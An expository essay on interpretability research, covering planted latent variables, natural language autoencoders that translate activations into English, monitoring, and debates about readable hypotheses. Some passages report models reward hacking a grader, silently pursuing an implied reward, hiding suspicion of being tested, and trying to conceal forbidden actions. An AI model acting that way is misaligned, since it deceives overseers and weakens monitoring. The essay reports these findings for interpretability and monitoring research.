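Researchers can compute the exact posterior for an artificial process, but not for English, because nobody knows all of its hidden variables. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore adds a known hidden variable to generated English. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, writes 400,000 short documents while a program adds one of eight fixed patterns to its activations, which slightly changes its choice of words. These patterns are the hidden variable's states, and they are arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of a word), the program keeps the current pattern with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea chose patterns that were unrelated to one another and hard to recognise in the text.

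A new transformer with 110 million weights then learned to predict the documents without any information about the patterns. For comparison, Jerpelea computed the posterior of an ideal observer who knows the rules of the ring and every probability that Gemma assigns. The ideal observer's top guess about the current pattern was right 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the new network's activations was right 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The probe matched the ideal observer's probabilities with an R² of 0.49.

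Another network learned from documents in which the pattern could jump to any of the other seven states. On the ring documents, its probe still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 per cent. Most of the fit therefore comes from recognising which pattern is influencing the current words rather than from knowing how the patterns follow one another. The remaining difference seems to come from the ring, because it vanished before the first change of pattern in each document, where knowledge of the ring can't help.

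Jerpelea also asked whether the network arranges the eight states in a ring internally. A simple plot of the average activations for each state misleadingly showed a perfect ring. Shortly after a change, the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and these traces alone would produce a ring. The ring vanished from the plot when Jerpelea used only the opening stretches. A direct search for a circle in the right order then found one that accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. The true order fitted best of the 2,520 possible orders, whereas in the comparison networks it ranked near the middle.

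This is good evidence that the ring is there, but Jerpelea found it only by looking for that ring. The probe likewise had to be trained on an ideal observer's probabilities. To look for a posterior about tampered cameras, researchers would first have to think of tampering as a variable and collect cases in which they knew how probable it was. They would miss the network's other hypotheses. Jerpelea mentions two slightly broader results. In follow-up work, Shai's group gave transformers data with several hidden variables at once and found a separate belief state for each. Sarfati and colleagues found that an existing language model, given numbers drawn from a bell curve, tracks the curve's mean and spread.

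Some newer tools do not require anyone to name the variable first. The Jacobian lens, developed by researchers at Anthropic, turns the activations in a model's middle layers into a list of words. It uses estimates of how small changes in those activations affect later ones, averaged over many positions in text. If a model has to identify a country before it can name the capital, for example, a good lens would list the country. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a version that groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group and discards most of the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it found such intermediate variables more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary. A list of words is still far from a hypothesis, since it doesn't state how the country and the capital are related.

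### Translating activations into English

A full description in English could state such relations. One way to get it is to train a language model, called a decoder, to answer questions about activations, as *LatentQA* does using activations paired with questions and answers. The researchers have to know the right answers, so they use cases such as a model that has just been told to talk about quantum mechanics. They have to hope that the decoder also works when the activations contain information that they did not put there.

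Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without known answers. As Anthropic explains in its own account of the work, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. The researchers instead check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. They train two copies of the model that they want to understand:

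1. The verbalizer receives the activations from one point in a text, h, and writes a description, z, of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces its best guess at the original activations.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between its guess and h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

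They measure success by the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their finished systems for three Claude models score 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some systems began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on descriptions in which another model, Claude Opus 4.5, guesses from the text what a language model would be thinking about at that point. This first stage alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. It keeps the later descriptions readable, but they start out as one model's guesses about another, and the researchers say they did not study the resulting biases carefully.

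### Checking the translations

The two copies might develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the sentences carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it and translating it into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

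The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

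That edit might have worked only by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in its instructions implied a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit did not tell it to. But the effect is fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers before any edit, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

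Other evidence can sometimes confirm a description. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

The verbalizer often invents details about the text that the model is reading, so it is hard to know which of its claims to believe without outside evidence. For a passage on Korean history, for instance, it named a historical source that the passage never mentions. Claims were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in a text. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not reliably enough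 to test individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. All these comparisons concern claims that people can check against the text, which they cannot do for claims about the model's thinking.

The verbalizer may also add inferences that the activations don't contain. Suppose a medical model's activations represent only a fever and a cough. A verbalizer trained on medical text might write "suspects pneumonia", inferring the diagnosis from those symptoms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the method's most worrying weakness. It also complicates one of their best results. They studied a model that other researchers had taught about supposed flaws in an automated grader, using documents about an invented Oxford study, and then trained to exploit those flaws. AI agents with the verbalizer could discover that the model exploited the grader without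 seeing the training data, and some of the descriptions even named the study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too. The experiment shows that the verbalizer is useful to an investigator, but the study's name could have come from what the verbalizer had already learned rather than from the activations.

Decoders that answer questions have a similar problem, and they can use the question itself to guess the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such decoders and found that rewording a question could change the score by 10 percentage points in either direction.

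To understand what a Bayesian learner believes, a person also needs its probabilities, which the descriptions don't reliably supply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions showed suspicion. The rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate also tended to fall when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected if it tracks what the model represents. But they warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being in a test. The measure can be used to compare suspicion between two situations, but not as a posterior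 probability.

The descriptions can also leave things out. In the investigation of the grader-exploiting model, a verbalizer trained on a later layer never mentioned the grader's flaws themselves, though it mentioned some of the habits that exploited them. Each description also covers only a single point in a text and doesn't explain the calculation that led there. Describing every point is impractical for texts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

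### From full explanation to monitoring

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from the goal closest to Microscope AI, which was to fully understand networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. Anthropic uses such tools as a basis for monitors on deployed models, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

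Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly practical. People have often monitored models by reading the reasoning they write before answering, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also needs to investigate cases where its models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and those investigations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

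A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure. Both teams still interpret networks, but for a narrower purpose. A monitor has to detect that something is wrong while the network keeps making the predictions, whereas microscope AI would need a description complete enough for people to make the predictions without the network.

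Cammarata, who is still hopeful about full explanations, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that misleading early evidence led researchers to give up on reading networks directly. In one well-known image network, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. The usual explanation was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they have too few neurons. Cammarata instead blames flaws in that network's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary design improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata adds that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, but calls the overall argument a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers would still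 have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a prediction.

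## Whether people can understand hypotheses that are large or use unfamiliar concepts

People might not understand a large network even if every neuron had a clear meaning, because there could be billions of neurons and some could stand for things people have no concept of. Hypotheses written as rules or programs could have the same problem. Most of the readable hypotheses researchers have produced so far fit on a page and use familiar words, so they don't show whether much larger or stranger ones would be readable. An online exchange in 2022 set out the main positions.

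### What the labels contribute

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts with a standard example from research on causality. The season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler both make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. A diagram of five boxes joined by arrows can represent this, and it looks very easy to understand.

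Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that most of this clarity comes from the words in the boxes. The mathematics never refers to them, so the same five boxes could describe something else entirely:

| Box | One set of labels | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Season | Season |
| B, which depends on A | Rain | Room temperature |
| C, which depends on A | Sprinkler | Exercise |
| D, which depends on B and C | Wet pavement | Quality of sleep |
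| E, which depends on D | Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day |

If the labels were random strings, the model would make the same predictions, but nobody could tell what they were about. For Wentworth, interpretability is the task of connecting a model's parts to things in the world. In a neural network, that might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees. In a network of causes, it would mean removing the labels and working out what each box stands for, which he thinks is just as hard. He adds that we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because nobody is tempted to think they know what an unnamed neuron means.

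Statisticians have had this worry for decades. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements, such as test scores, by a few hidden factors. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name the factors and then imply that these "have a reality of their own". If "verbal ability" is only a name for whatever certain tests have in common, it adds no information beyond the correlations.

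The diagram still has structural interpretability without labels on its boxes. A reader can see that once we know D, learning B or C gives us no more information about E, and can calculate how a change in A would affect E. But a reader has to know what the boxes stand for to add knowledge from outside the data, such as the doctor's knowledge that a clinic had mixed up two drugs.

The argument is also weaker for variables that somebody measures. If "sprinkler" is the reading of a sensor on the valve, and "season" comes from a calendar, the names describe where the numbers came from, so nobody has to work out what the variables stand for. Wentworth's argument applies mainly to latent variables, which the learner invents. Replying to a similar objection, he said that even in programs written by people, variables often come to hold something other than what their names suggest, and that this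 causes many common bugs.

Another commenter imagined a hand-coded tree detector that looks for green pixels. The commenter called it interpretable because anyone can see in advance that it will fail in a wood in winter, while Wentworth called it uninterpretable because it doesn't detect trees. They agree about how the program works and disagree only about its name. A reader who looked at the code would soon suggest calling it a "green-pixel counter", which would make it readable. People can correct a bad label when there are only five boxes or one short program, but with a billion boxes they would have to rely on most of the labels without checking them.

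### Large models that people already use

Xuan works on probabilistic programming, in which people write statistical models as programs. In *All of xuan's Comments + Replies*, Xuan accepts that learned programs often have uninformative variable names, but treats this as separate from whether their structure is readable. In practice, designers of systems that learn such programs choose a hypothesis space whose structure people can follow, as with the programs that draw characters and the kernels that describe time series. Xuan expected that informative names could be added later, since researchers were already using ordinary language to guide the search for programs, and language models to make deliberately obscured code readable again.

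Someone else in the discussion proposed a general law that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Xuan answered with three large models that people built and use:

- Unity, a game engine, which models how objects move and collide.
- RenderMan, Pixar's software for making images, which models how light behaves.
- GLEAMviz, which simulates how epidemics spread around the world.

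No single person understands all of any of these, but Xuan considers them far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models.

The examples work because their users can ignore most of the code. Someone who wants to change the strength of gravity in a game doesn't have to read the part that draws shadows. Suppose a model has 1,000 parts. If any part can affect any other, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. If the parts belong to 50 modules of 20 parts each, and modules affect one another only as wholes, there are 9,500 pairs of parts within modules and 1,225 pairs of modules, about 2 per cent as many in total. Most questions concern only a few of these pairs. Wikipedia is also too large for anyone to hold in mind, but people can find and understand the article they need.

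Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees that the proposed law is exaggerated. He claims only that a model simple enough to interpret is too simple for an AI with general, human-level abilities. Such an AI would need a model of the whole world, including the fact that tyres are usually black, the old etiquette rule against wearing white after Labor Day, and a sense of when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. Byrnes expects this model to be perhaps a billion times more complicated than the programs that draw characters, and doubts that its structure would stay readable. He also asks how anyone would put English labels on the intuitions that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics, or that Martin Luther King used in writing a speech.

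Byrnes and Xuan agree that a learned program would probably be more readable than a neural network of similar ability. Xuan sees this as a reason to build such programs, but Byrnes thinks both would be unreadable and the difference would be little comfort.

A later review printed with Wentworth's post makes the same point with numbers. If one method needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a task and another needs 5,000, the first is clearly more interpretable. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the first may still be more interpretable in some sense, but nobody will understand either. At one parameter per second, a person would get through 5,000 in under an hour and a half but would need over 30,000 years for a trillion. A commenter replying to the review doubts that the saving would even be that large. The commenter thinks a probabilistic model needs far fewer parameters only when people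 already understand the process well, as in physics experiments, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model does as well as any.

Xuan's examples show that a model too large for one person to understand can still be usable. They don't show that a learner would produce such a model, because people designed all three and divided the work so that they could understand each other's parts. Scientists also have to explain their results to colleagues who did not do the work. A learner rewarded only for accurate predictions has no such reason to keep the parts of its model separate. Xuan recognised this difficulty and said that writing such programs automatically was "only in its infancy". Language models have since become much better at writing programs, as the kernel-writing agents of Suwandi and colleagues show, and they give variables sensible-looking names without being asked, though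 the names may be wrong.

### What explicit inference saves

Another commenter took a position between Xuan's and Byrnes's. The commenter argued that a very large network of causes may be unreadable, but it produces its answers by a known procedure for combining evidence, whereas any part of a neural network could be doing any kind of calculation. If researchers took a neural network apart and found that it was doing Bayesian inference over some enormous set of causes, they would regard this as a great advance, even if they couldn't yet read the causes. People who build a Bayesian learner directly know from the start that it works this way. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, though he noted that a network of causes and a neural network are both just circuits in which each part depends on only certain others.

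Shai and colleagues had to fit a probe to find a posterior in even a small transformer, whereas anyone can print the posterior of Tenenbaum's number-game model, which computes it explicitly. This advantage is smaller when the hypotheses are arbitrary programs, as in Solomonoff induction, because any of them might contain a reasoner with goals. Explicit inference therefore reduces what people have to inspect only if the hypothesis language also limits what each hypothesis can compute.

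### Experiments with readers

These arguments assume that a person who can read a model will make good use of it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model's predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants could either see its formula or see only its output. The models gave practically the same predictions, so any difference in what people did came from what they saw.

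People who could see a formula with only two facts were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing the formula did not make them follow the model more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overloaded them.

This is a warning for anyone who wants people to read hypotheses for safety, because much of the purpose is to catch mistakes. It also means that readers who can predict a model's outputs, which is the usual test of readability, may still miss when those outputs are wrong. The result doesn't settle the question of size, though. Eight facts are far fewer than a model of the world would contain, and the formula adds all of them together, so readers can't ignore any. Xuan's argument depends on people being able to consult one part of a large model at a time, which these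 participants had no chance to do. They were also members of the public doing an unfamiliar task, and an engineer who works with the same simulator every day might do much better.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

A short hypothesis can also be unreadable if it uses a concept its readers lack. Chess is well suited to studying this because people have built up knowledge of it over centuries and can check a move much more easily than a scientific theory. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue.

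Many of AlphaZero's chess concepts were familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that many human chess concepts could be calculated accurately from the network's activations, although AlphaZero was trained without human games and was not rewarded for thinking like a person.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), explains the method. It treats a concept as a direction in the network's activations, written as a list of numbers v with one number for each activation. To find each concept, a program solves

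minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small tends to set most of those numbers to zero, leaving only the ones necessary to represent the concept. A concept can concern a single position or a sequence of positions. Schut and colleagues were mainly interested in sequences because they wanted to find the ideas behind AlphaZero's plans.

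They then discarded most of the concepts they found, using two tests. A concept had to contain information that appears in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but not in its representations of human games. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI system that did not know the concept had to do better at a relevant task after learning it.

Schut and colleagues turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with the rook and keep attacking on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then tested again. All four became better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested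 that they understood its plans.

This is good evidence that people can learn some concepts that no person taught a machine. It is weaker evidence about concepts in general, because Schut and colleagues kept only those they had already been able to teach to another system. The four players were also among the people best able to learn such concepts. The study compares them with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain part of the gain.

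Schut and colleagues note that describing such concepts might require new language, and they avoided the need for it by teaching through examples. The grandmasters could use the concepts in new positions without anyone defining them. That might be enough to improve someone's chess, but to audit a hypothesis, a person needs to know what a variable stands for, including in cases unlike the examples, and a set of puzzles can't guarantee that.

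The concepts may also have been easier to learn because they often combine familiar ideas, though in ways that go against the usual principles of chess. Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero applies them more freely. A grandmaster who already understands regrouping only has to learn when to do it. As Barnes suggested, people may have no such starting point for what AlphaFold has learned about proteins.

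### When one learner's concepts can be translated into another's

Wentworth later worked on his own objection that labels are not part of the mathematics. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a latent variable must correspond to a concept that someone else already has.

They imagine two Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different latent variables. Each learner's latent variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common. In other words, once we know the latent variable Λ, learning one observation tells us nothing more about the other:

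P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could work out hers, whichever latent variable Bob happens to use. The answer is that hers must also satisfy a second condition, called redundancy. It must be possible to work out its value from either observation alone:

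Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent variable that meets both conditions is called natural. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Given the temperature, the molecular motions in two small regions that are far apart are nearly independent, and we can find the temperature by measuring either region.

Redundancy is enough because if X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's variable, the two observations have it in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must contain Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Mediation then holds trivially, since learning X₁ again adds nothing once we know it. So if Alice's variable is a function of every latent variable Bob could use, it must be a function of X₁, and by the same argument of X₂.

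Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and is flipped twice. Alice explains the results by the bias. Bob uses the result of the first flip and expects the second to match it with probability 2/3. They assign the same probability to every possible pair of results, but nobody could recover the bias from Bob's variable, because a single flip doesn't reveal it.

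Now suppose each observation is a batch of 1,000 flips. Either batch gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the bias is approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a simpler variable, the side that came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's result, compared with 1 bit for a completely unknown yes-or-no answer. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, about 6 per cent of the possible coins.

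Their theorem limits how uncertain the simpler variable can be for somebody who knows only the latent variable that explains both batches:

remaining uncertainty ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 · ε(redundancy)

The two ε terms measure how far each condition is from holding exactly. The flips are independent given the bias, so the first term is 0, and the limit is about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows the coin's bias can therefore nearly always tell which side came up more often. But knowing that most flips were heads doesn't tell them the bias, which could be 0.6 or 0.9. The side that came up more often is a redundant variable but doesn't mediate, so it isn't natural.

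If Alice and Bob both have natural latent variables for the same observations, each can work out the other's. This could help with the pump example from the Scientist AI proposal. Suppose metal particles in the oil and the pump's pattern of failures each show with near certainty whether the seal is worn, and are otherwise unrelated. Any learner that predicts both correctly and fully explains their connection must encode whether the seal is worn, whatever it calls its variables.

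### What the theorem leaves out

Many observations have no natural latent variable. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be read from both observations and accounts for everything they share. For example, if lubricant hides the wear in a pump, an inspector's report doesn't reveal whether the seal is worn. A person's intentions are probably even harder to read, since a single remark or action seldom settles what they are. The theorem doesn't guarantee that translation is possible in such cases, though it may be.

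Even when the guarantee applies, it only ensures that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell point out that Alice and Bob still have to find out which of their variables correspond. The translation may also be very hard to compute. If Bob's latent variable is the raw data of a photograph, it determines whether the photograph contains a husky, but a person given only the pixel values would not understand Bob's hypothesis any better.

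The approximate version has another weakness for safety, because its error is an average over all cases. Suppose somebody tampers with a camera once in a thousand recordings. The total uncertainty about whether a given recording is genuine is only 0.011 bits, so a limit of 0.12 bits, like the one for the coin, would hold even if Bob's variables contained no information about tampering. The same is true of any event rarer than about one in 60. The approximate version is useful for rare events only if its conditions hold much more precisely.

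The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions. People usually want to read a learner's hypotheses because the learner predicts better than they do, and then the theorem applies only to the observations on which the person and the learner agree. It could still help people find familiar concepts in a better learner, such as the temperature of a gas in a model that also predicts things no physicist can. But the guarantee would not cover the new concepts that Schut and colleagues were looking for.

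Wentworth and Lorell see reasons for optimism in how much different minds have in common. Babies can learn a word from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. Networks trained separately also seem to develop similar internal representations. The human concepts in AlphaZero are further evidence of this overlap, at least in a game where people and AlphaZero face the same board and rules.

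### A test of the two forecasts

None of this evidence comes from people trying to use a large hypothesis that a machine learned by itself. Xuan and Byrnes disagree about that case, and an experiment could approach it by gradually broadening what a learned model covers. The learner would write its model as a program and name the variables, working first from the records of one kitchen, for example, then a whole house, then a town. At each stage, the program would have to predict about as well as a neural network trained on the same records. Otherwise, it might stay readable only by leaving out whatever was hard to express.

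Participants would predict the program's answers in situations unlike those in the records and look for a fault that the researchers had planted, such as a rule that classifies wet floors as clean. One group would get the program with its original names, another would get the same program with random strings for names, and a third would get only examples of its answers. The first two groups could search the code and run parts of it.

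Suppose that people with the named program take ten minutes to find a fault among a thousand parts. If Xuan is right, finding one among a million parts should take only somewhat longer, because readers would go straight to the relevant module. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parts, the search would take about a week without breaks. If Byrnes is right, then as programs grew, people would eventually do no better with the program than with examples alone. The comparison with random names would show how much of the benefit comes from labels. The researchers could also swap a few names and see whether anyone noticed, since Wentworth's main worry is that people will trust a wrong label.

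Researchers could run the smaller stages now. The largest would need a learner that can write a broad model of the world as a program, which nobody has built yet. *Research Agenda*, a proposal to develop a process that produces such models, gives three to five years as an optimistic estimate and less than a decade as a realistic one. It draws on Wentworth and Lorell's work for one of its main difficulties. A program that modeled much less than the whole world would still be informative, because Byrnes's argument implies that readers should start to struggle long before the model covers everything.

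## Whether a readable hypothesis can predict well and still be what does the predicting

The experiment that could settle the dispute between Xuan and Byrnes needs a readable program that predicts about as well as a neural network. If readable hypotheses usually predict worse, people will have a strong reason to use opaque ones. A learner could also avoid this loss of accuracy by showing people a readable hypothesis while something else does most of the predicting, but that would defeat the purpose of making the hypothesis readable.

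### Tables of noisy data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict, so people who want good predictions generally have to accept complicated models. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that accuracy and simplicity don't conflict for most noisy tabular data, meaning tables with one row per case and uncertain outcomes, such as medical or loan records. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Examples include a small decision tree and a sum of one curve per column.

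The reply builds on another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film that gives four accounts of the same murder. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one. If the set is large, it probably contains some simple models.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows this with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will default. FICO released the records for a competition to explain opaque models, and the organisers thought that no readable model would be accurate enough.

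| Model | Accuracy | Readable |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees combined) | 69.7% | No |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | No |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | No |
| One decision tree with seven end points | about 72% | Yes |
| Sum of scores for 11 features | 72.3% | Yes |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | Yes |

Accuracy varies by about 2 percentage points between test samples, so the readable models are no worse than the others, though not clearly better.

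*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 paper, gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that simple, accurate models exist. The argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ. A ball of radius δ around a good complicated model therefore contains a simple model, which must also be good if the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. If four such balls fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models.

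Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that predict about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this partly to how analysts work. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models fit chance patterns in the data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts notice this and restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well. Noise also limits how accurate any model can be. If 30 per cent of people with identical records default, no model can be right about more than 70 per cent of them.

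Readable models seemed to predict worse partly because the methods used to find them searched poorly. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. He was judging CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree by rules of thumb and doesn't check whether a better one exists. Programs can now search for the best small tree directly, and one found the best small tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds.

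Readability can even improve accuracy indirectly. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods predicted no better than a weighted sum of the inputs, and engineers at the power company could read the weighted sum. Their comments helped Rudin's team correct the data. The doctor who knew about the mislabelled drugs would help in the same way.

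A Bayesian learner can also lose predictive accuracy by using one hypothesis instead of averaging over many. If two hypotheses have equal priors and their log-likelihoods differ by 1, the worse one still has 37 per cent of the better one's posterior weight. A large Rashomon set therefore usually means a widely spread posterior. Rudin would let people choose a member of the set that they understand and trust, whereas a Bayesian learner would average over the members. In the stroke study by Letham and colleagues, the average of many rule lists predicted better than a single list. Both used the same language of rules, so the difference came from averaging.

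### Recent measurements

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares a readable model with nine others on a test group of 88,413 survey respondents. The readable model is an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate curve for each input. It scored 0.8430, and the best of the opaque models in its main comparison scored 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences below 0.005 as unimportant. The readable model also took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for the whole test group, while the highest-scoring opaque model took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

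Equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same individual. The readable model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with those of models built from many trees, but at only 0.83 with those of two large pretrained networks. The FICO models also relied on different columns. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate increased the boosted trees' error by 18 per cent but the two-layer additive model's by only 1 per cent. If that estimate became unreliable after a bank adopted one of these models, the boosted trees would lose much more accuracy. A reader can see which columns a readable model uses, but can't learn this from equal test scores.

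Newer opaque models may also be raising the standard for prediction. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, much as Lake and colleagues trained a transformer on artificial number games. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 over 49 datasets, while XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees, averaged 0.828. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.047. The comparison included no readable model, so it doesn't measure how much readability lowers the score. But much of the evidence for readable models is that they match methods like XGBoost, which may no longer be the best on many tables. On noisy tables, then, the loss from using a readable model is often close to zero, but it could be a few hundredths where the newest networks do well.

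### Images and language

Rudin accepts that very complicated networks dominate in vision and language, and attributes this to the lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so noise doesn't limit how accurate a better model can be. The argument about balls also fails here, because it assumes that every good complicated model has a simple one nearby. Many networks can label photographs about equally well, but no rule about pixels short enough to fit on an index card comes close to any of them.

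Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, tested this on pictures of creatures from Palworld, a video game. They chose the game because it came out after most of the models they used had finished training, so those models could not already know the creatures. Decision trees that worked on pixels, and that people couldn't read, averaged 68.2 per cent accuracy over seven tasks. Written descriptions of the creatures, which a language model applied to the pictures, averaged 95.7 per cent.

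In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) measured how much worse a language model does on language tasks when its instructions have to be in words. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that takes the place of written instructions in the model's input. Training adjusts the numbers until the model does a task well. They trained a second model to translate soft prompts into English, then used each translation on its own as an ordinary prompt. On average, the translations kept 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance. This was better than the baselines, so the translations contained relevant information. A better translator might keep more, so the figure doesn't show how much of a soft prompt is impossible to put into words.

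Despite these losses, short hypotheses did well on images when a large opaque model processed the pictures. In the bird experiment of Feng and colleagues, a short list of questions matched an image-recognition network, and the Palworld descriptions also did well. In both cases, the hypothesis described how to use the opaque model's output, and did not have to explain how to recognize features such as feathers from pixels.

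### What the interpreter supplies

Suppose a guide for labelling dogs contains the sentence "a husky is a large, fluffy dog". The sentence is useful only to an interpreter that already knows what dogs and fluffy coats look like. Barnes's blind labeller, who had only the numbers for each pixel, would need an enormous guide to do the same job.

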